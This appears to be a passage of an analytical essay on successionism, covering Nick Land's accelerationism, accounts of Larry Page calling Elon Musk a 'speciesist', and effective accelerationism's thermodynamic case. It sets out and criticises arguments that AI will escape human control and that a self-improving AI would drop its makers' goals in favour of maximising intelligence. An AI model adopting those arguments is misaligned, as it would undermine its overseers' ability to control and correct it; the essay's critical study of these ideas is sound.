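Land first showed a clear interest in cybernetics in "Circuitries" (1992), according to Triple Ampersand (2025). He thought philosophers were wasting their time debating how people ought to think about technology, because technology was "increasingly thinking about itself". Guariento (2017) quotes a line in which Land says that people who set technology against nature or culture are showing a "phobic resistance" to being pushed aside. But a view can be true even if people hold it out of fear. Someone who is afraid of losing their job to a machine, for example, may be right that they are about to lose it.

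*Machinic Desire* makes a clearer political argument. Land thought that removing markets from an economy would be like removing the cortex from a brain, and would leave only a wreck. He therefore argued that revolution must move away from socialist regulation, towards "ever more uninhibited marketization". He saw society itself as the enemy and did not expect revolution to end in a better one. He wrote that the forces of production were "going for the revolution on their own".

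The essay ends with Freud, who wrote that an organism wants to die only in its own way. Land replied that death has its own path through the organism. Mackay and Brassier explain that he meant a tendency in all matter to break out of the structures that contain it, not a wish to die. On this view, species and civilisations are temporary obstacles, and a superintelligence would presumably be one too. Land never fully explained whether AI would be the goal of this process or another structure to be broken down.

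Plant and Land first presented "Cyberpositive" at a conference on drug culture in 1992 and published it two years later. It opens with the lines "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together" (Plant and Land, 1994). They listed the troubles of the time, including AIDS, software viruses, refugees and burning cities, and claimed that humans were misinterpreting them. In their view, what people experience as collapse is the assembly of something new. Reynolds quotes a blunter line, "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind". No event could count against this theory, because it treats prosperity as evidence that capitalism is accelerating and disaster as evidence that the future is assembling itself.

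Land did risk a date in "Meltdown", which he wrote in 1994. He described a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth while governments grow more paranoid and try to regain control. He borrowed the "Turing cops" from Gibson, whose police stop AIs from becoming too powerful, and named the whole apparatus of defence the "Human Security System". Then he listed the thresholds at which history speeds up:

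1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011 ...

The first gap is 256 years, the next is 128, and each gap after that is half as long as the one before. If we count 1500 as step 0, the formula is:

year = 2012 − 512 ÷ 2ⁿ

Infinitely many more steps would fit into the year after 2011, so the series reaches its limit in 2012. Land's most famous sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," appears directly below the dates.

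This pattern is much more extreme than Moravec's forecast of computing power. Land's thresholds come faster and faster until no time is left between them, whereas a quantity that doubles every year gets very large but is never infinite on any date. Land did not explain what had happened in each year, and anyone can generate such a list by choosing an end date and a first gap. Humans were still in charge of the world after 2012.

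Land's remarks on AI in the same essay have proved more accurate. He contrasted expert systems, which follow rules and data prepared by people, with "connectionist" AI, which is built on networks. He expected connectionist systems to develop suddenly and in ways that no one could predict from theory or past behaviour. Neural networks did come to dominate AI, and the companies that train them still cannot reliably predict what they will do. This supports his view that AI would be hard to control, but it doesn't show that capitalism is an intelligence or that humans are finished.

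### The end of humanity, or the end of "Man"?

Plant's book *Zeros + Ones* (1997) is about women and machines escaping male control together. Men had treated both as tools for their own purposes. Yet women had done much of the work that led to computing. Plant gave a central role to Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published a program for a calculating machine that Charles Babbage never finished. As machines grow complex enough to do things nobody planned, the men who own them lose control. Women who work and communicate through the same networks gain more freedom to act for themselves.

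She did not think anyone was directing this. In a passage Reynolds quotes from the book, she argued that nothing could take the credit or the blame for runaway change, because cultures are too complex for anyone's efforts to explain what happens to them. She told Reynolds that cultures flourish and die as species do, and that this was painful for the communities that ended up on the "scrapheap of history". Some communities therefore lose out in her account, but humanity does not have to die out.

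Land used some of the same ideas. In "Meltdown" he expected AI to appear as a feminised alien that its owners would treat as property and that would have to be cunning from the start. His interest in feminism was older than his interest in computers. In "Kant, Capital and the Prohibition of Incest" (1988) he had argued that women could bring down the system of nation-states and patriarchy because they had nothing invested in it.

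Eshun was interested in race. In "Motion Capture", an interview that the CCRU published in the same swarm as "Meltdown", he credited the critic Mark Sinker with connecting the artificial humans of the film *Blade Runner* to slavery. He also described how the black musicians who invented techno in Detroit copied the accents of white English pop singers to sound alien in America. Slaveholders had denied that black people were fully human, so it makes sense that some black artists would rather become something else than ask to be accepted as human.

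People who remember the group disagree about how much of this survived. Peter Heft, editor of the 2024 reprint, quotes Nicholas Blincoe, who took his doctorate at Warwick in 1993. Blincoe recalled the CCRU as more feminist and queer than its reputation, and thought Land's papers were unusual in heading straight for death.

If "the end of the human" means that people stop measuring everyone against one ideal of what a person should be, then nobody has to die or lose control of anything. It is hard to read Land this mildly, because he called man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome, and his theory leaves people with no function once machines can reproduce themselves.

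The group's later answers became stranger. Reynolds saw a chart on the wall in Leamington Spa that divided history into primitive society, the despotic state and capitalism, followed by a post-human phase called "Unuttera". The name referred to a monstrous entity at the end of time. Members attributed some of their discoveries to a Professor Barker and were reluctant to say that he was imaginary. The allied art collective Orphan Drift ended its book *Cyberpositive* with the words "human viewpoint redundant", and seemed to Reynolds to believe that people would soon leave their bodies and become pure spirit. Plant said that she could not go along with the number mysticism, and that she was not used to being the sensible one.

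### What Moravec promised and Land left out

Land shared Moravec's belief that competition would put machines in control, but he dropped everything that was supposed to make this bearable. He replaced Moravec's image of the machines as our children with images of invaders, escaped slaves and a virus. In his account, the humans who build the machines are mostly trying to save on wages.

Land did not expect these successors to inherit our values. He wrote that capital neutralises all values by giving everything a price, so the process that produces the successors would already have eroded any values we might want to pass on. On his account, humans could not retire comfortably either, because a state that could tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension would be part of the Human Security System, which he expected to collapse.

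Land came closest to reassurance in one line of "Meltdown": "Intelligent infections tend their hosts." A parasite does better if its host stays alive, but only while it needs a host, and Land had already identified in "CyberGothic" what would end that need.

Land was no more encouraging to people who hoped to join the machines. Mackay and Brassier note that some readers in the 1990s mistook him for one of the Extropians, whose cheerful Californian futurism his work opposed. In "CyberGothic" he described the desire to preserve the self forever as a decadent and corrupting Western dream.

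Land's view is bleaker than Moravec's and in one respect more consistent. Moravec admitted that his arrangement of taxes, pensions and obedient robots was unstable, so Land only removed what Moravec already expected to fail. But Land also dismissed every attempt at control as paranoia. An arrangement that would eventually fail might still last for generations, which would matter enormously to the people living under it.

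### Prediction, celebration or performance?

The essays' precise predictions have a poor record. The date in "Meltdown" was wrong. The general claim that markets and machines will displace people has no date, so it could still come true.

The group's writing is also celebratory. Reynolds heard "gloating delight" in how the group wrote about capitalism's destructive power, and its collective essay "Swarmachines" ends with the boast "alienated and loving it". An essay in e-flux quotes Land describing underground dance music as "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor."

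The unit gave no argument that succession would be good. Land thought the question made no sense. He wrote in "Meltdown" that a person would need to be insulated from an infection to judge it from outside, and that since nobody is insulated from capitalism, the only remaining test is how well it spreads. This is a bad argument, because someone with influenza is not insulated from it and can still tell that it is bad for her, however well it spreads.

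More of the writing makes sense if it is read as performance. According to Mackay and Brassier, Land stopped trying to describe the process from a distance and tried to take part in it, writing texts meant to speed up what they described. This is why "Meltdown" reads like a film trailer and why he recited poetry over jungle records. On this reading, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" is closer to advertising than to a forecast.

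But if Land's essays are advertisements or performances, they are not evidence that machines are bound to replace us. It is also odd to try to accelerate an outcome that is certain. Mackay and Brassier see this tension between Land's denial that human will directs history and his apparent longing to push beyond every limit. They defend him by arguing that he was only following a force that runs through people whatever they intend. If so, the same must be true of anyone who campaigns to slow AI down, and the theory gives us no reason to side with Land over them.

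### Critics and defenders

Judith Williamson, a cultural historian who had argued with the group in public, accused them of "inevitabilism". She told Reynolds that the excited talk about flows of capital excused people from morality, although history contained huge acts of courage and altruism. She also thought they used ideas from physics and chaos theory as metaphors while denying that they were metaphors. Goodman insisted that the analysis was materialist, because the same patterns really appeared at every scale, from geology to culture. That may be true of some patterns, but a shared pattern does not prove a shared cause, since ocean waves and share prices both rise and fall for different reasons.

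Many years later, Land answered the point about human will in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, arguing that institutions had become too slow to decide anything before events overtook them. This argument is better than any about time travel because people can check it, but it is weaker than the claim that nobody could ever stop the process, since people can reform slow institutions.

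The critic Benjamin Noys named accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), as a criticism. Accelerationists assume that capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, so the way out is to make it more extreme. Noys saw no reason to expect this, since intensifying capitalism may only produce more of it, harming the same people. In later work he added that fantasies of fusing with the machine turn what workers have to endure into a source of pleasure.

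Mackay and Brassier admire Land, which makes their objections more telling. In the 1980s, Land described global capitalism as "passive genocide" and wanted to release the forces that would destroy it. He later denied that anything lay beyond capitalism, a commitment that they say no evidence could refute. By then he also believed that all organised matter, down to cells and rocks, holds something captive. They ask why capitalism should be the only thing on Earth able to free it.

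Fisher made a related criticism in "Terminator vs Avatar" (2012). Deleuze and Guattari had argued that capitalism always rebuilds old attachments while it destroys them, so that the same economy breaks up villages and sells people nostalgia for village life. Land adopted their account of the destruction but ignored the rebuilding. Fisher thought capitalism could not leave humanity behind, because it depends on human workers, consumers and desires. This challenges the theory's central claim but doesn't quite refute it, since Land accepted that the capitalism of the 1990s depended on people and disagreed with Fisher about whether it always would.

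The essay in e-flux argues that Land's vision made more sense in the 1990s, because capitalism has since produced gadgets and stagnation instead of a runaway future. The claim of stagnation was easier to believe before the AI boom of the 2020s. Spike Art Magazine argues that Land's scenario has in some sense arrived, but as the "boring dystopia" Fisher described, in which workers have weaker protections and human intellect slowly erodes.

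Land's defenders do not usually claim that he was right about everything. Mackay and Brassier argue that moral dismay does not prove him wrong, and that his account of how capitalism works its way into people's minds shows that the usual picture of humans as free agents is outdated. Lara Translate's *The no-human future*, a summary of Vincent Lê's essay in *Aeon*, describes Land's aim as showing that reality does not need us. That can be true without implying that we should hasten our own end.

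Wark (2017) offers a different defence in *On Nick Land*, arguing that readers should not assume Land's later politics were already present in his early work. Each decision a writer makes opens up several others, and the Land of 1994 could have taken a different direction. This seems fair to the other members of the CCRU as well, since Fisher started from many of the same ideas and became one of Land's sharpest critics.

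## Did Larry Page call Elon Musk a speciesist?

Larry Page had a much better chance of building the machines that Land and his students wrote about but could not build. In 2015 he was running Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind the year before. That summer he argued with his friend Elon Musk about the future of AI.

Page almost certainly called Musk a "specieist" for putting humans first. Musk is the only source for the more shocking claim that Page would have accepted human extinction.

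### Five accounts of one argument

The physicist Max Tegmark was at the party and published an account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Musk told the story in interviews, and in April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that there had been witnesses. Walter Isaacson included it in his biography of Musk, and *Time* magazine printed the passage as *The control key* (2023). Three months later, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the evening for the *New York Times*. Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that day's testimony.

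| Account | When recorded | How the teller knew | Date and place given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2017 | He was a guest | July 2015, party in Napa Valley |
| Musk's interviews | From 2023 | He took part | No firm date; late-night talks at Page's house |
| Isaacson, in *The control key* | 2023 | Quotes Musk, names no witnesses | Musk's 2013 birthday party, Napa Valley |
| Metz and colleagues | December 2023 | Interviewed two guests | July 2015, Musk's 44th birthday party, Napa Valley |
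| Musk's testimony | April 2026 | He took part, and was under oath | A 2015 meeting with Page |

Only Isaacson dates the party to 2013, and he is probably wrong. Tegmark, who was a guest, wrote about it within two years, so he is very unlikely to have got the year wrong. The *Times* reporters also give details that fit only 2015. Musk, born in June 1971, turned 44 that year, and they place the argument about a month before a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board on 14 August 2015.

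Isaacson's story depends on his date, however, so the date is not just a typo. He writes that because of the argument, Musk was dismayed to hear at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. Isaacson most likely merged several arguments into one. He describes Musk raising the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" during late-night conversations with Page. Observer also reports that Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and debated AI safety with him late into the night. Page may have made the same accusation more than once, in which case both dates could be right.

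### What did Page argue?

By Tegmark's account, Page defended what Tegmark calls "digital utopianism", the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. Page thought the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds run free and did not try to stop or enslave them. He argued that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

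Moravec had made most of these arguments in the 1990s, and Page could easily have met them through Kurzweil, his recruit at Google.

Isaacson reports a shorter exchange. Musk warned that without safeguards AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since a conscious machine would be just as valuable. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, which Page considered sentimental nonsense. Page called him a "specist", and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

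In Metz and colleagues' account, the two men sat by a fire pit after dinner, and some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen. Page, who has a vocal cord condition, spoke in a whisper. He said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case we were doomed.

In court, Musk described a much starker conversation. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes him as saying he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" According to Musk, Page replied that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk testified that he called this insane and that Page then called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI.

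These accounts attribute different beliefs to Page. In Tegmark's, he seems to welcome digital life as the next stage of evolution because he expects it to treat humans well. He predicts a good outcome and wants to hurry towards it. In the *Times* account, he expects some humans to become part of the machines. He comes closer to indifference in Isaacson's account, where he dismisses a warning that mentioned extinction, but he speaks only about machines surpassing humans and the value of the machines' minds. Musk's testimony is the only account in which Page accepts that everyone might die.

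Page might have said it. Someone who thinks a machine's consciousness is worth as much as ours could easily say such a thing, especially late at night in front of an audience. But people also tend to remember an opponent's position as more extreme than it was, and it is easy to conclude that someone who refuses to worry doesn't care if we all die. Musk may have misremembered his own inference as Page's reply.

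The oath adds a little weight to Musk's version, because lying in court is a crime. But an honest witness can still misremember a conversation from eleven years earlier, and Musk was asking the jury to see him as the person who had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls him "an unreliable narrator" who often says things that are plainly false, though he also credits Musk with many sincere beliefs.

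Tegmark is a better witness, though not a neutral one. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to the book, describes Tegmark as a personal friend of Musk, who made a large donation to Tegmark's institute. Yet Tegmark gives Page a coherent and even attractive position, which someone trying to make Page look bad probably wouldn't do. The *Times* interviews offer some further support, but the reporters do not name the two guests. Tegmark could have been one of them, so their account may not be independent.

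Page does not seem to have given his own version in public, so everything we know about his side of the argument comes from other people, and nobody has publicly asked him whether he would still welcome digital life if it killed us. His silence proves little, because he has said very little in public about anything for years.

We can be confident that the argument happened, that Page defended digital successors, and that he accused Musk of bias towards his own species. It is unclear whether Page approved of human extinction, or how serious he was about any of it. According to Metz and colleagues, many guests looked astonished but amused, and went to bed thinking they had heard another of Silicon Valley's esoteric party debates.

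### Is this why OpenAI exists?

According to Roytburg's report, Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls this an "oft-told story".

The dates don't fit Musk's claim well. Emails made public through the lawsuit show that Sam Altman proposed an AI lab to Musk on 25 May 2015, arguing that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. On 24 June, Musk agreed to all of a more detailed plan. If Page first used the word in July, Musk had already agreed to the project. Isaacson's date of 2013 would fit much better, but Musk told the court that the conversation took place in 2015.

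Musk's fear of AI went back to at least 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told him that a hostile superintelligence could follow humans to Mars. Musk fell silent, then invested $5 million in DeepMind so he could monitor its work. When Google moved to buy the company, he tried to prevent the sale but failed.

The insult may still have made Musk more determined. Within weeks of the party he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI before the end of the year. Evidence filed before the trial supports the broader claim that the founders wanted an alternative to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to this evidence, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than profit-driven companies would. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and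 talent, and "there was no counterbalance."

But Musk might have wanted a counterbalance to Google because he feared for humanity or because he wanted to beat Google. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk cared most about winning the race. He also said Musk had wanted a for-profit company in which he owned more than half the shares. According to Axios, Savitt implied in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt's job was to discredit Musk, so his claims need as much caution as Musk's. The two motives are also compatible, since a man who thinks only he can be trusted with AI will want both safety and control.

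Accounts also differ on why the friendship ended. Musk once called the insult "the last straw", and the *Times* reporters say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. In court, however, Musk said that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. Fortune (2023) also treated the hiring as the breaking point.

SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether Page said what Musk claims.

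### Musk and the biological bootloader

In every version of the story Musk speaks up for humanity. His own remarks about machine successors have become much less clear.

On 3 August 2014, almost a year before the party, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was "increasingly probable". He plainly disliked the prospect then. On 2 April 2025 he repeated the forecast, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", but no longer said he hoped it was wrong. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, which quotes both posts, interprets the second as a sign that he had given up after a decade of trying to save the human future. But it also finds some awe in the post and argues that being a bootloader need not be bad, comparing it to the way immigrants who came through Ellis Island left their old cultures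 behind to give their children a better life.

In court in April 2026, Musk similarly likened AI to a very smart child whom you can't control once it has grown up, but can teach to be honest and good. After a long podcast interview earlier that year, Mowshowitz had concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survived, and would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz's paraphrase may be uncharitable, but if it is accurate, Musk had come to hold a view close to the one he attributes to Page and calls insane.

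*Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on 4 October 2026 Musk announced he would say "SI" instead of "AI", after President Trump ordered the change of name. A supporter remarked that Musk had been "calling it SI in 2014", and Musk replied on 5 October with his post on the "success condition" for a biological bootloader. He was probably alluding to a joke he had posted in 2014, to which he added a new ending.

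Many readers did not take it as a joke. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, quoted by Torres, wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and made his endgame clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to mean that humanity was building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also recently suggested that AI models have moral status. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets the remark more mildly, saying that Musk restated an old warning more hopefully but kept his concerns about safety.

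Musk's words fit either interpretation. A success condition tests whether a program has done its job, so Musk was saying what would count as success if humanity's job is to start up a superintelligence. He did not say that humans should die, or that starting up a superintelligence is humanity's only purpose. A computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, but even on the mild interpretation, Musk was describing a future in which humans have lost control.

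Musk told Isaacson something similar in an interview later that month, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). He found it hard to imagine humans staying in charge if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological. "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he said. He also wanted people to write more utopian stories about AI, because AI systems learn from what is online. He suggested that an AI might be something like a gardener.

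Musk expects humans to lose control, hopes they will be treated well, and now seems willing to call that outcome a success. He does not appear to want humanity gone, but by the definition used here he is at least a mild successionist. He may change his mind again, but Musk has stated his view himself, whereas we know Page's only from other people.

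## Does effective accelerationism accept the replacement of humans?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) publicly defends the digital successors that Page defended at a private party, and claims support from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Its founding text accepts the replacement of humans, because it advocates trusting a process that could well lead there and doesn't require that humans survive it. But many people who adopted the label only wanted technology to advance faster for the benefit of humans.

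### From Warwick to the blogs

When Benjamin Noys named accelerationism in 2010, he was mainly criticising French thinkers of the 1970s. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, lists Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. Noys did not mention Land by name in that book and made the connection explicit only in 2014, according to Vincent Lê's essay in *Aeon*. (The report in RealClearBooks dates the word to 2008, which may refer to an earlier use outside the book.)

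A 2011 collection, *Fanged Noumena*, made much of Land's writing available again, according to Wikipedia's *Nick Land*. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing manifesto for accelerationism. They wanted to use the technology that capitalism had produced to free people from work, and their version did not involve replacing humans. They thought Land had confused speed with acceleration, since a system can keep getting faster without changing direction. White supremacists later used the word "accelerationism" for terrorism meant to bring about social collapse, which is unrelated to AI.

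Land had moved to Shanghai and adopted far-right politics. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment", a long essay against democracy. In 2013 he began writing a blog called *Xenosystems*, where he made his most careful argument about AI.

### Would a superintelligence keep the goal we gave it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared intelligence and motivation to two axes at right angles, with possible minds all over the graph. A superintelligence could have the goal of curing diseases or making as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence alone would not make it prefer one to the other. This is why people who work on alignment fear AI but also have some hope, since a powerful AI could have a good goal if its makers knew how to give it one.

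Land thinks a self-improving mind would not stay loyal to any such goal. His argument runs through several posts and goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever an AI wants, it will get more of it by surviving, acquiring resources, using them efficiently and thinking creatively. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called these "basic AI drives", and defenders of orthogonality accept that they exist.
2. All the goals we find in nature began as means to something else. In a passage that appears in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that nature "has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, and hypertrophy is overgrowth.
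3. A mind that improves its own thinking will examine its goals as well as its methods. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but humans worked this out and still use contraception.
4. More intelligence helps with every goal. A self-improving mind will therefore come to value intelligence above whatever its makers asked for, and minds that hold back will lose to minds that don't.

Land also rewrote a well-known thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes killing now, and by the same reasoning an AI would protect its current goal. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. If he refuses it, he is trusting his present values over better thinking, and Land asks what anyone could trust more than intelligence.

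The usual reply accepts the argument's first step but denies that it leads to the last. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers adopting intelligence as its final goal. It judges the change by its current goal and rejects it because it would lead to fewer paperclips. It will still make itself as intelligent as it can, because intelligence helps it make paperclips, so an AI that values intelligence for its own sake has no obvious advantage over it.

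The blogger jessicata, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point in *Book review xenosystems*. She expects that a friendly AI and a paperclip maker would agree on almost everything for millions of years, including harvesting the sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy, and would disagree only about how to use the resources afterwards. She sees no good reason to think a superintelligence with a fixed goal is impossible, though she is less sure that anyone could build one. She also rejects Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as independent axes, because less intelligent minds have muddled preferences that become more consistent as they think better.

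The human example only partly supports Land's argument. It shows that a mind can ignore the "goal" of the process that produced it, which is a problem for anyone trying to align an AI. But humans did not come to value intelligence above everything else, and most care much more about their families.

Even if Land is right about what superintelligences will want, we might have good reason not to build one. *Artificial Will* explains that defenders of orthogonality refuse to infer values from the nature of intelligence because that would derive an ought from an is. Pollack adds that if nature sets no purposes for us, he is free to choose his own, and he sides with the "monkeys", Land's term for humans with merely human concerns. Land replies that nobody can think about whether to obey the "will-to-think" without already obeying it. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*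 (2025) attacks such positions for making themselves immune to reasons. Land's reply is also weak because someone can use reason to conclude that other things matter more than maximizing it.

### A joke that became a movement

E/acc began in audio chats on Twitter. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an informal transcript of one such chat, records its founders' recollections. Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, said that thinking about how physics had produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of a nihilistic period. He met another anonymous user, bayeslord, and the two talked at three or four in the morning to audiences of perhaps five to twenty people.

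The name was a jab at effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. Bayeslord feared that AI regulation was leading towards worldwide surveillance and a world government. He thought Bostrom had recommended both in a 2019 paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation, though Bostrom was more hesitant than that.

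Verdon announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He and bayeslord set out the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon in December 2023, according to Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023).

### The argument from thermodynamics

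The *Notes* begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", which they trace to work by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. The Crooks relation compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is in reverse:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[β(W − ΔF)]

Suppose a scientist pulls open a folded molecule in warm water, then reverses the motion to let it fold again. The water jostles the molecule, so the work she does varies from one attempt to the next.

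- **P_F(W)** is the probability that pulling the molecule open takes an amount of work W.
- **P_R(−W)** is the probability that she gets the same amount of work back when it folds.
- **ΔF** is the difference in free energy between the open and folded states. It is the work she would need if she pulled infinitely slowly and wasted nothing.
- **β** is 1 divided by the temperature times Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, 1/β is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is roughly the energy of one thermal jostle.

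If W is 15 of these thermal units and ΔF is 10, the other 5 units are lost as heat. Since exp(5) is about 148, an attempt that uses 15 units is about 148 times as likely as a reverse attempt that gives back 15. If 10 units were lost, the ratio would be about 22,000. The losses in everyday life are vastly larger, which is why broken eggs never reassemble.

England asked what this implies for matter with a steady outside source of energy, such as chemicals in sunlight. Particles sometimes absorb enough energy to rearrange themselves and then lose it as heat, which makes it hard for them to return to their earlier arrangement. After many such changes, the particles may look as if they had adapted to their energy source, even without genes or a designer. England proposed that this could help explain how lifelike structures arise.

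The *Notes* draw a much larger conclusion, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. The Crooks relation does contain an exponential, but it compares a process with its reverse, not one possible future with another. In the example, we can't infer from the figure of 148 whether anyone will ever pull on the molecule. England's theory does compare different outcomes, but the outcome depends on how stable each arrangement is and how easily the particles can reach it, as well as on the heat lost on the way. Heat lost in the past is also different from an ability to use up energy in the future.

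Even if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, there would be little reason to expect it to favour civilisation. An exploding petrol tank uses up its free energy much faster than a car driving on the same petrol. Most of the entropy in the observable universe is in black holes.

The *Notes* then treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as further cases of the same tendency. This is consistent with physics, since animals and companies need free energy, but physics doesn't predict it. The *Notes* also claim that we need not fear intelligent "zombies" without consciousness, because conscious minds would have a thermodynamic advantage. But thermodynamics has no laws about consciousness, and bacteria have flourished for billions of years, apparently without it.

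The economic part of the argument is stronger. The *Notes* cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they interpret to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's capital is in companies that don't grow and half in companies that grow by 20 per cent a year. Average growth is 10 per cent in the first year and about 10.9 per cent in the second, because the growing companies now make up more of the economy. If every company grew by 10 per cent, the average would stay at 10. Verdon therefore wants governments to let many people try many things, and he doubts that any regulator understands a complex society well enough to steer it.

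This is a good argument for competition between bakeries or software companies, where most failures hurt only a few people and the rest of the economy can learn from them. Verdon admits that more variety also means more potential for disaster, but expects the benefits to be worth it. The theorem does not guarantee this when a single failure could cause human extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it.

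### From "the universe favours it" to "we should help"

The *Notes* say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. Her nutrients might return to the soil, but that is no reason to let her die. Philosophers often call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, and a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* accuses e/acc of making it.

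According to the same critic, e/acc supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Inevitability would not make the outcome good, and if nobody could resist the process, Verdon would have no reason to start a movement against regulators.

A better reply would not derive values from physics. The *Notes* say that life and intelligence are a very special state of matter, and that preserving them requires energy from beyond the solar system and minds that can run on something other than living tissue. Many people who don't care about entropy could agree that a universe with minds is better than one without. They could then argue that societies that keep growing and adapting are the most likely to preserve minds. This argument avoids the naturalistic fallacy, but it gives no special place to *human* minds.

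### Does Verdon want humans to survive?

The *Notes* say in their best-known line that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They then describe Beff and some others as "post-humanists" and say that the "light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars. The *Notes* add that building the technology for this is one of the best ways to speed up the growth of civilisation.

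None of this is a call for humans to die. The *Notes*' word for the move, "transduced", could refer to uploading, which would be a kind of merger. The *Notes* also describe new kinds of minds as evolutionary "forks", and a species can survive when another branches off from it. But they dismiss attachment to the human form as "anthropocentric" and compare it to the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They point out that we would not exist if our ancestors had been afraid of forks, but all the earlier human species are extinct.

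The *Notes* are clearer about control. They tell us to have "faith" in a process that nobody directs and warn against top-down attempts to steer it. If the process gives power to AIs, a consistent reader of the *Notes* would have to allow it. Humans losing all control counts as replacement even if they survive, so e/acc's founding text is successionist on this point. Vox goes a little further and describes e/acc as wanting advanced AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity". The *Notes* don't say this outright, but they set no limit on how much the process may harm us.

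Verdon sounded different in the 2023 conversation. He said that clever friends had become depressed about the future after reading warnings about AI, and that he had heard of some who killed themselves. He wanted to spread an "ideology of positivity" and a culture that valued building things. The investor Marc Andreessen, who was also taking part, asked whether e/acc meant more technology and economic growth because stagnation was harming people's welfare so much. "Nailed it," said Verdon. He may have been happy to agree with a famous supporter, but the definition he accepted was entirely about human benefit. On the page for his interview with Verdon, Lonsdale likewise presents e/acc as an answer to movements that make people distrust technology, and hopes for a cultural renaissance in the West.

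Others in the 2023 conversation were more explicit. One speaker pointed out that most people in history had lived in misery, with starvation and death in childbirth, until technology improved their lives. Another expected AI to make everyone smarter and called for more possibilities "for the human race as a whole", but he also suggested that designing a general AI as a slave to human wishes might be immoral. Someone who wants both would have to explain why machines that are free and far more capable than humans would keep serving them.

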